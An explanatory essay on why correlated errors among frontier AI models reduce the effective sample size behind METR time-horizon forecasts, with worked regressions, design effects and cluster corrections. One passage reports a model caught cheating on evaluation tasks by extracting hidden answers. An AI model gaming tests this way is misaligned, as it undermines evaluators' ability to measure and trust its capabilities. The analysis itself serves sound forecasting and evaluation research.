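# Dependence among frontier AI models and the effective sample size of capability trends

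## From a list of models to a forecast date

A capability trend is a line fitted to the measured performance of AI models, plotted against their release dates. Forecasters extend such lines to estimate when AI will reach some milestone, such as the ability to do a month of software work unaided. They usually compute the interval around that estimate as if each model were independent evidence. This assumption is doubtful for frontier models, which are those at or near the best measured performance when they came out. Many of them share a developer, a pretrained network, training methods and test tasks, so twenty models may provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give an estimate the same variance.

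The best-known trend comes from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with 50% success, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. By extending this trend, they estimated that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They first fitted a curve for each model and then a line through all the models.

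### The horizon of a single model

METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length. Where it has no usable human times, an expert estimates the length. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

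Short tasks mostly end in passes and long ones in fails. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that runs between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. With β = 1, a task a quarter as long as the horizon has an 80% chance of success. Real curves are a little shallower. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

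METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. Tasks come in families of similar problems, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of sixteen counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR fits each model's curve separately, as it points out in a research note on its modelling choices, so one model's results don't affect the estimate of another's horizon.

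The curve fitting does not use release dates either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical account of METR's chart, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress that the exponential growth is an empirical finding and not a product of the curve fitting. They also call the assumption that all the pass-fail results are independent "certainly wrong", though the fitted curves, they add, may still be right. That assumption concerns the runs within the first stage. Fitting the trend line introduces a second assumption, that whole models are independent, and the interval on a forecast date depends on it.

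### The line through the horizons

In the second stage, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances from the points to the line. Every model has the same weight, however uncertain its horizon. Kwa and colleagues tried weighting the points and found it made little difference.

Let x be a model's release date in years and y the base-2 logarithm of its horizon in minutes, so that a rise of 1 in y is one doubling. Write x̄ and ȳ for the averages over the n models. The slope of the line, in doublings per year, is

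b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Sxx, where Sxx = Σ(x − x̄)²

Sxx measures how widely the release dates spread. If the models' errors are independent and equally variable, the standard error of the slope is

SE(b) = s / √Sxx

where s is the typical scatter of the points around the line: the square root of the sum of squared vertical distances divided by n − 2. A slope is well determined when the points hug the line or when the dates cover a long period.

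This standard error depends on the number of models through Sxx, because each added model contributes a term to it. If an evaluator tests two nearly identical versions of every model instead of one, Sxx doubles and s barely changes, so the standard error falls by a factor of about 1.4, even though the second versions add almost no new information about the trend.

Two conversions turn the slope into the numbers that people quote. The doubling time in days is 365.25 / b. The milestone date, on which the line crosses a threshold y*, is

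x* = x̄ + (y* − ȳ) / b

Both formulas have b in the denominator, so an interval that is symmetric for the slope becomes lopsided for the doubling time and the date.

### Eight models from METR's suite

In the post that introduced Time Horizon 1.1, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models and printed the new values for eight, five from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. These eight are few enough to work through the methods by hand. The dataset is only illustrative, because it leaves out other models that METR measured and ends in November 2025. The last two columns below relate to the fit that follows.

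| Model | Release date | Horizon (minutes) | log2 of horizon | Value on fitted line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 14 March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.81 | 0.61 | +1.20 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 6 November 2023 | 3.6 | 1.85 | 2.42 | −0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 5 | 2.32 | 3.86 | −1.54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 | 5.91 | 6.05 | −0.14 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 | 6.92 | 6.44 | +0.48 |
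| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 101 | 6.66 | 6.71 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 | 7.74 | 7.30 | +0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 | 8.32 | 8.13 | +0.19 |

The average release date is in early November 2024, and the average of the logarithms is 5.19, which corresponds to a horizon of about 36 minutes. Sxx is 6.20, and the slope is 2.79 doublings a year, a doubling time of 131 days. The scatter s is 0.88 doublings, so the standard error of the slope is 0.88 / √6.20, or 0.35.

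The 95% interval extends 2.45 standard errors on either side of the estimated slope. This multiplier comes from Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom, the number left after fitting a slope and an intercept to eight points. With plenty of data it would be 1.96. The interval for the slope is 1.9 to 3.7 doublings a year, which corresponds to a doubling time of 100 to 190 days. METR's own fit to its models since 2023 happens to give the same doubling time of 131 days, with a narrower interval of 107 to 161 days that METR obtained by resampling tasks and runs but not models.

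A horizon of 167 hours is 10,020 minutes, or 13.29 on the log scale, which is 8.10 doublings above the average. At 2.79 doublings a year, the line rises that far in the 2.9 years after November 2024 and crosses the threshold in about October 2027. The threshold is almost five doublings above Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, while the whole dataset spans six and a half.

The interval for this date must account for error in the line's height as well as its slope. At a date x, the standard error of the line's height is s√(1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx), which grows with distance from the middle of the data. The resulting 95% band contains 167 hours at dates from January 2027 to January 2029. This range extends sixteen months after the central date but only nine months before it, because a given error in the slope shifts the date more when progress is slow. The range applies to the line, and a single model one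 s above the line would reach the threshold about four months before the line did.

METR published the eight horizons used here before March 2026, when it fixed a mistake in its curve fitting. It reports that the fix lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Lowering the horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by the full 20% would reduce the slope from 2.79 to 2.69 and lengthen the doubling time to 136 days, a small change compared with the width of the interval.

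### Newer horizons and the index alternative

The frontier has advanced a long way since November 2025, and measurements of it have become less precise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a horizon of roughly 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. The suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has human completion times for just five of them. A handful of tasks can therefore change the estimate. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped to about 7 hours.

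In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its running list, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current tasks. In June, METR (2026) found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how evaluators treated runs where they caught the model cheating, for instance by extracting the hidden answer to a task.

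*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is the latest update, dated 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies partly on reporting by The Information, METR has added much longer tasks. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. The line through the eight older models does not reach 40 hours until January 2027, so the frontier seems to be slightly ahead of that line, although comparing results from two task suites limits how certain this can be.

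The problems with individual horizons only partly affect the slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human task times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Another advantage of the eight older horizons is that they are all far below the 16-hour limit, with the longest at 5.3 hours.

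Such trends are commonly fitted to either time horizons or the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, in which a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The paper estimates all the capabilities and difficulties jointly, from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and finds that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The public index rescales these units. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong,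 2026) reports that those two models led the index by November 2026. Nguyen and Fithian observe that the index can draw on many benchmarks because its scale has no outside anchor such as human time, but that this also makes a point on it harder to interpret. The slope of a trend in the index is measured in points per year, so it has no doubling time, but the regression and its standard error work the same way as for time horizons.

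### What "independent" assumes

The last column of the table lists the residuals. A residual is a model's measured score minus the score that the fitted trend gives for its release date. GPT-4o has the largest residual in magnitude, at −1.54 doublings, because the trend gives it a horizon of about 14 minutes and METR measured 5. Residuals are estimates of the errors, which are deviations from the true trend and can't be observed. The two differ because least squares fits the line so that the residuals add up to zero, even when the errors don't.

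Errors are independent when knowing one model's deviation from the trend doesn't help predict another's. Even large errors can be independent. For the eight models, assuming independence means that learning o3 was truly above the trend would give no reason to change a guess about GPT-5, which the same company released four months later.

The assumption that models' errors around the trend line are independent can fail in two ways, which call for different remedies. First, models may form clusters, which are groups whose errors are likely to be correlated. For example, a developer may make several models by further training one base model (a pretrained network). If the base model was unusually good for its date, all its descendants will tend to lie above the line. Second, errors may be correlated in time, which is called autocorrelation. A model released soon after one above the line is then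 likely to be above it too, whoever made it.

Either failure can change the standard error through the covariances between the models' errors. The error in the slope is a weighted sum of the models' errors, in which each model has the weight (x − x̄) / Sxx. The variance of this sum has one term for every model and one for every pair of models. If the errors are independent, the pair terms are all zero and the variance simplifies to the square of s / √Sxx, with s as the estimate of the unknown spread of the errors. Eight models form 28 pairs, so the figure of 0.35 is right only if those 28 terms are zero or cancel out. Otherwise, the true variance differs from the computed one by a factor called the variance inflation, which can be above or below 1.

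## Why frontier models are not independent observations

The eight models form 28 pairs. Thirteen of these join two models from the same developer, with ten pairs among OpenAI's five models and three among Anthropic's three. The other 15 pairs join an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model. They aren't independent either, because developers learn from each other and METR tests all their models on the same tasks.

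Models' errors are correlated when a shared influence arrives unevenly, for instance when it reaches one company a year before the others or lifts the whole industry within a few months. Every large developer also gets more computing power each year, but if this improves all their models at a steady rate, the slope of the trend already includes the effect and none of it remains in the residuals. Uneven influences differ in which models they connect and how long they last, so no single correction deals with all of them.

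### Several releases from one base model

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict text from a very large collection, which produces the base model. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions, write code and solve problems. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

A model's capabilities depend heavily on its pretrained base. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that later methods mostly harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced. Kaplan (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to forecast its strength after pretraining.

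Releases built on an unusually good or bad base model therefore share an offset from the trend line, but that offset can change over time. Suppose the first release is one doubling above the line and a second follows six months later, when the line has risen by 1.4 doublings. The base is unchanged, so any improvement has to come from further training. If further training adds the full 1.4 doublings, the second release is also one doubling above the line. If it adds less, the second residual is smaller and may be negative.

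Outsiders often have to guess which models share a base. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) noticed that two unreleased models on METR's graph of capability-index scores for Anthropic models had the same dates as public ones. dprkay took each pair to be two checkpoints, or saved states, of one pretrained network. The scores within a pair differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the graph's trend of 29 points a year. If this is right, the second model in each pair adds almost no information about the trend. But the evidence for a shared base is thin, because two separately pretrained models from the same company might also score alike if they were ready at the same time.

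### What a developer keeps when it changes the base

A company usually builds a new base model with much of the same staff, data, software and computing equipment as its predecessor. Some components stay in use for years. *gpt-oss*, OpenAI's documentation for two models whose weights it published, describes a tokenizer (the component that splits text into units) that extends the one in GPT-4o and o4-mini. A tokenizer alone is unlikely to change a model's time horizon much, but persistent weaknesses in how a company trains its models could.

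OpenAI's pretraining record may contain an example. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight segments to the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models, a measure of how badly the base models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) attributes the faster decline to OpenAI failing to scale up pretraining for two years, then applying two years of research at once in a model code-named Spud, which dates from around March 2026. gw doesn't claim certainty but thinks other explanations have to beat this one.

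If gw is right, OpenAI's models were held back together for about two years and then moved up together. An error of this kind links one company's models across several base models, so grouping the data by base model would miss it. The perplexity figures can't show how many doublings of the time horizon the error would amount to, because OpenAI measured how well the models predict code, not whether they succeed at tasks.

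Developers also differ in what they train their models to do well. In *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant recalls that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was so good at software engineering that people suspected it had been trained with reinforcement learning, and that it kept up with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on such tasks. METR's original measurements roughly support the comparison with o1. Kwa and colleagues found a horizon of 29 minutes for the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 39 minutes for o1, a difference of less than half a doubling.

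If a developer specializes in software, its models gain only on measures that reward software skill. Their scores would rise on METR's suite, which is mostly software tasks, and much less on an index that covers many subjects. Two models from that developer can therefore have correlated errors on one capability trend and nearly independent errors on another.

### Distillation and other links between companies

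Distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), links their errors with a delay. Suppose a student exactly matches its teacher's horizon six months after the teacher's release. The trend line has risen by 1.4 doublings in that time, so the student's residual is the teacher's minus 1.4. The student may be below the line while the teacher is above it, but their residuals are perfectly correlated because any extra half doubling in the teacher becomes an extra half doubling in the student.

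In practice the copying is partial, and how much it matters is disputed. The NSA, CISA and FBI made the strongest case for its importance in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory they issued in September 2026. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (units of text) from American models since at least late 2024, and they describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. They also name some of the models involved, alleging, for example, that Moonshot used GPT-4o data for Kimi-K2 and Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi-K3.

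An analyst could draw a family tree of models from these lists, but would need to check the dates. According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. The dozen includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, but the agencies date R1 to early 2025. GPT-5 can't have been used to train the original R1, so the list either covers later versions of DeepSeek's models or is imprecise about timing.

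The November 2026 Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The cases it describes are smaller and better documented. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models.

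A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side offered a measurement, and both have a stake in the answer. The volumes suggest that distillation supplements pretraining rather than replacing it, since the agencies cite billions of tokens, while OpenAI pretrained gpt-oss on trillions. But a small amount of text can matter a lot in the second stage of training, where developers teach the skills that METR tests.

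This disagreement affects how much information the Chinese models' scores add to a trend. If distillation explains most of their progress, their scores largely repeat information from the American models' scores, but they add more if distillation is one factor among several. The eight models here include no Chinese ones, so the question matters mainly for larger datasets that mix frontier models with followers.

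Published research spreads progress more evenly. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different pairings of public training recipes and public text datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Anyone could use these improvements, so they are a plausible common cause of progress across companies. However, the experiments used little computing power and only public material, and the best developers also have private data and methods.

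Public advances that developers adopt at a steady pace are part of the slope, but when many companies adopt an important method or dataset at about the same time, their errors become correlated. Shared suppliers of training data and researchers who change employers can also spread methods. Their effect on capability scores is harder to isolate, because outsiders seldom know what a supplier sold or what a new employee brought.

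### The arrival of reasoning models

In late 2024 developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress then sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early scores on each of four capability measures and compared how well each predicted later scores, mainly those from the next six months. On three measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, the best predictions came from separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then progressed about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

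The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of earlier data for detecting a change in trend. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train heavily with reinforcement learning. A change in training can therefore raise the scores of many companies' models at the same time on some measures without affecting another.

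*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* attributes the acceleration to reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining in scale. If that effect ended soon, it would have moved the long-term trend forward once, by less than a year. All later models would keep the gain, but progress would return to its earlier rate. A single straight line fitted across such a jump overstates that rate and predicts milestones too early.

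Of the eight models, only the last five are reasoning models. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the horizon rose from 5 minutes to 60, or 3.6 doublings, while the fitted line rises by only 2.2. The data include no model between these two, so we can't tell whether the rise was a sudden jump or nine months of fast growth.

The acceleration may not have been industry-wide at first. A later entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, splits the Epoch index by company. The slope of the overall frontier roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, but this was a speedup in OpenAI's models, which dominated the frontier at the time. The slope for Anthropic's models did not roughly double until late 2025. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist suggests that both companies made the same transition to large-scale reinforcement learning about a year apart,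 although Anthropic's later data are sparse and noisy.

Which errors are correlated depends on when each company speeds up. If all companies speed up together, models released in the same period deviate from the trend together, whoever made them. If one company speeds up a year before another, its models that year are above the common trend line and the other's are below it, so the two companies' errors are negatively correlated. The 2025 residuals weakly fit this second case. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 are almost half a doubling above the line, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 are slightly below it, and its Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November, is above it. But these differences are small compared with the overall scatter of 0.88 doublings.

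### Release dates that bunch together

Frontier models tend to come out close together. Willison (2026), a programmer who reviews new models on his weblog, described GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 as a single inflection point, after which many harder coding problems became solvable. In November 2026 he compared two more new rival models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Developers have an obvious reason to respond to a competitor's release with their own, but we can't tell from the dates alone whether they did.

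Five of the eight models came out in a nine-month span of 2025, after only three in the fourteen months from March 2023 to May 2024. This bunching doesn't correlate errors by itself, but models released close together share whatever was affecting the industry at the time, and they provide less information about the slope. OpenAI released o3 only 36 days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The fitted line rises by less than 0.3 doublings in that time, a third of the typical scatter, so the two models provide much more information about the level of the frontier in spring 2025 than about its rate of growth.

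Competition can also distort release dates. If a developer holds back a finished model for two months, the trend line rises by almost half a doubling in that time and the model's residual falls by the same amount, which is about the size of o3's residual. A rival's launch could prompt several developers to hurry their releases, which would raise all their residuals. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis with estimated training dates in place of release dates and report that their results were largely robust to this and other changes, so timing seems to be a modest problem for the long-run trend, though it could matter more for a short one.

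The rule for choosing models adds a further dependence. Epoch AI says that both it and METR have by default counted a model only if it beat every earlier one. One lucky score therefore raises the threshold for all later models, and a model that falls just short is left out of the data. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress when there is only less time between points. Epoch AI therefore repeated its analysis with values interpolated for every day between record-setting releases, and with all the main numbered releases of three companies. It reached the same broad conclusions. The eight models here don't strictly follow the record-setting rule, since Claude Opus 4 has a shorter horizon than o3.

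### The same tasks and the same software

Models tested on the same tasks share measurement errors, whoever made them. METR's tasks vary widely in difficulty for AI models, even when they take people equally long. If the suite happens to contain many tasks that are easy for models, every model's horizon comes out too long. Kwa and colleagues describe the errors in individual horizons as highly correlated between models, and are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one horizon. In later notes on the method, one of the paper's main authors at METR adds that this correlation makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise than their separate error bars suggest.

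A uniform error of this kind shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope, but some shared errors affect only part of the data. If METR's estimates for the long tasks without human completion times are systematically too high or too low, the error affects recent models far more than early ones. The apparent acceleration of 2025 could then be partly an artefact, as METR's notes acknowledge.

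Models run with the same software can form smaller groups whose results are correlated. In the original study, METR ran most models in one scaffold, a program that lets a model issue commands and see the results. It used different scaffolds for o1 and o1-preview, which struggled to use tools in the common one. METR also spent two to three engineer-weeks each on adapting its setup to o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but made at most minor changes for the other models. A weakness in the common scaffold would lower the results of the models run in it, but not those of o1 and o1-preview.

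METR's results are direct evidence that models succeed and fail on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues calculated the correlation between two models' success rates across tasks, which averaged about 0.73 over all pairs. Much of this correlation arises because short tasks are easy for nearly every model and long ones are hard. To remove this effect, they calculated how far each model's success on a task was above or below the rate predicted from the task's length and the model's horizon, as a fraction of that prediction. The average correlation then dropped to 0.38, compared with 0.71 for raw success in the same analysis. So other features of the tasks make them unexpectedly easy or hard for many models at once.

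*Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (Ududec, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, offers a partial explanation. Ududec calculated the gap between each model's success rate on each task in METR's data and the rate predicted by the logistic curve, then correlated these gaps between models. The gaps are for single tasks, unlike the residuals from the trend line. The correlations formed blocks, meaning that the curves' errors were similar within certain groups of models.

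He then tried a different curve. It treats a long task as n steps that must all go well. If pᵢ is the chance of getting step i right after the earlier steps have gone right, the chance of completing the task is

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ = e^(−(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)), where sᵢ = −ln pᵢ

Here sᵢ is the surprisal of step i, which is small when success is nearly certain. Ududec modeled total surprisal as growing as a power of task length, adjusted for each model and each task. This curve eliminated the blocks among models but not the similar blocks among tasks.

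The blocks are therefore weak evidence of common ancestry. If shared base models had caused them, a new formula for task length would be unlikely to fix them, although the adjustments for individual tasks may have absorbed some real similarities between models. A simpler possible explanation is that the logistic curve has slightly the wrong shape, so it errs in the same way for models of similar ability. Ududec presents this as early work and did not link the blocks to particular developers.

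### Failing together and deviating together

Studies with far more models also find that language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard, against 13% for random guessing, and 60% of the time on the smaller one, against 33%.

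Sharing a developer explains only a little of this. In a regression for the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. On the smaller leaderboard, the effect of sharing a developer was 2 points. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, the effect was not statistically significant. More accurate models agreed more in all three datasets, even after the regression accounted for these links.

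Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, checked the effect of accuracy more strictly. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group, to keep distillation and continued training from distorting the result. Their similarity measure subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. Similarity still rose with capability, and harder questions didn't account for much of the rise.

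Very high agreement can also be evidence that two models share an origin. Kim and colleagues found that when two of Meta's Llama models, one of which adds vision to a related text model, were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public statement connecting them. Such a match strongly suggests a common origin, but grouping models by developer would put the two in different clusters.

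But shared mistakes do not show that models deviate from a capability trend in the same direction, because a model's residual depends on how many tasks it passes, not on which ones. For example, a trend might predict that two models released on the same day will each pass 50 of 100 equally weighted tasks. If both pass the same 50, they make identical mistakes, but both residuals are zero. If each passes 60 and they share only the 36 passes expected by chance, their mistakes are unrelated, but both models are ten passes above the trend.

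The correlations of 0.73 and 0.38 therefore can't substitute for the correlation between errors around the trend. They do show that a different selection of tasks would move many models' horizons together, which is the measurement problem. Testing whether a good base model or a developer's methods keep a family of models above the trend line requires residuals from several releases in each family.

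Eight models allow only a rough check. OpenAI's five residuals average almost exactly zero, and so do Anthropic's three, so there is no sign that either company has a lasting advantage. Over shorter periods, OpenAI's models seem to move together. GPT-4 1106 and GPT-4o are both well below the line, while o3 and GPT-5 are both above it by nearly the same amount. Shared methods could produce that pattern, but so could fitting a straight line to a trend that bent upwards when reasoning models arrived.

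## Effective sample size when models share errors

The effective sample size is easiest to derive for an average. Suppose an evaluator measures n models that came out at about the same time and averages the logarithms of their horizons to estimate the level of the frontier. Each model's error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², because each pair counts twice:

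Var(average) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Independent errors would give σ²/n, so the last bracket is the variance inflation. Dividing the number of models by it gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If ρ = 0.45, a figure drawn from work on modelling the lineage of language models, eight models are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, twenty to 2.1 and a hundred to 2.2. n_eff never exceeds 1/ρ, here 2.22, however many models the evaluator adds.

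The effective sample size has a ceiling because the models share part of their error. Each model's error can be split into a part common to all the models, with variance ρσ², and an independent part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The variance of the average over n models is then ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. Adding models shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged.

Shared errors limit how much researchers gain by adding language models to a panel of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. A second method, which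 doesn't assume that all pairs of judges are equally correlated, gave 2.16. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member.

Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. For the model whose ratings were least correlated, collecting more raised this only from 1.81 to 1.89, and the ceiling was 1.99.

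The variance of vote counts can also be used to estimate the loss, without calculating pairwise correlations. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models voted on each software package. The number of positive votes per package had a variance of 1.17, compared with 0.38 for independent voters. The variance was 3.1 times as large, so the five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

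All of these correlations are between answers to individual items, not between models' errors around a trend.

### Kish's design effect

Frontier models are unlikely to be equally correlated with one another. A more realistic assumption is that they form clusters, with correlation ρ between two models in the same cluster and none between clusters. If every cluster contains m models, the variance of the average is inflated by

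1 + (m − 1)ρ

This is Kish's design effect, the variance of an estimate under a complex survey design divided by its variance in a simple random sample of the same size. The survey statistician Leslie Kish coined the term in 1965, according to *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* by Kalton, Brick and Lê. Household surveys often interview several people in one neighbourhood to save on travel, and neighbours tend to be alike, which raises the variance. Dividing n by the design effect gives n_eff, as before.

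The ceiling now applies to each cluster separately. With ρ = 0.45, a cluster of three models has a design effect of 1.9 and counts as 1.6 independent models, and no cluster can count as more than 2.2. Adding new clusters, however, increases the effective sample size without limit. A forecaster therefore learns much less about the level of the frontier from a developer's fifth release from one base model than from the first release from a new one.

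Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish’s formula for design effects*, derived the formula by assuming equal correlation within clusters. They also showed that when clusters differ in size, the average cluster size has to be weighted towards the larger ones. For example, clusters of five and three have an average size of 4, but the weighted average is 4.25 because five of the eight members belong to the larger cluster.

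*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance decisions, has about 45 questions for each rule it covers. A model that gets one question right usually gets the others on the same rule right, with a correlation of about 0.9. The design effect is therefore about 40, and the 45 questions on a rule are worth about 1.1 independent questions. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that even with a correlation of 0.1, clusters of 10 test prompts have a design effect of 1.9 and clusters of 25 have one of 3.4.

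METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a square-root weighting that counts a family of m similar tasks as √m tasks. Kish's formula gives the same total only if the correlation within the family is 1 / (√m + 1), which is 0.33 for a family of four but 0.09 for a family of a hundred. If the correlation were 0.33 in every family, a hundred similar tasks would be worth about three independent ones, but METR's rule, which has no ceiling, would count them as ten.

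### Why a slope differs from a mean

Kish's formula is for an average, but forecasters mostly want a growth rate. A slope compares later models with earlier ones, so the effect of a shared error depends on when the models that share it came out. If u is a model's error, the variance of the slope is

Var(b) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) Cov(uᵢ, uⱼ) / Sxx²

With independent errors, the variance of the slope reduces to σ²/Sxx. When errors are correlated, each correlated pair of models adds a term whose sign depends on the correlation and the two release dates. If the correlation is positive, two models on the same side of the average date increase the variance. For example, two late models that are both too high tilt the line upwards. Two models on opposite sides reduce the variance, because raising both ends of the line together doesn't tilt it.

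The economist Brent Moulton summarized this in a factor for regression slopes, which Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, explain for clusters of equal and unequal size:

1 + [Var(m)/m̄ + m̄ − 1] ρ_x ρ_e

Here m̄ is the average cluster size, Var(m) is the variance of the cluster sizes, and ρ_e is the correlation between errors within a cluster. The new quantity, ρ_x, is the correlation between release dates within a cluster. It is the product of two models' deviations from the average date, averaged over all pairs within clusters and divided by the variance of all the dates. It equals 1 if all the models in each cluster came out on the same day. It is around zero if the dates within a cluster are no closer together than the dates of other models, and negative if they tend to fall on opposite sides of the average.

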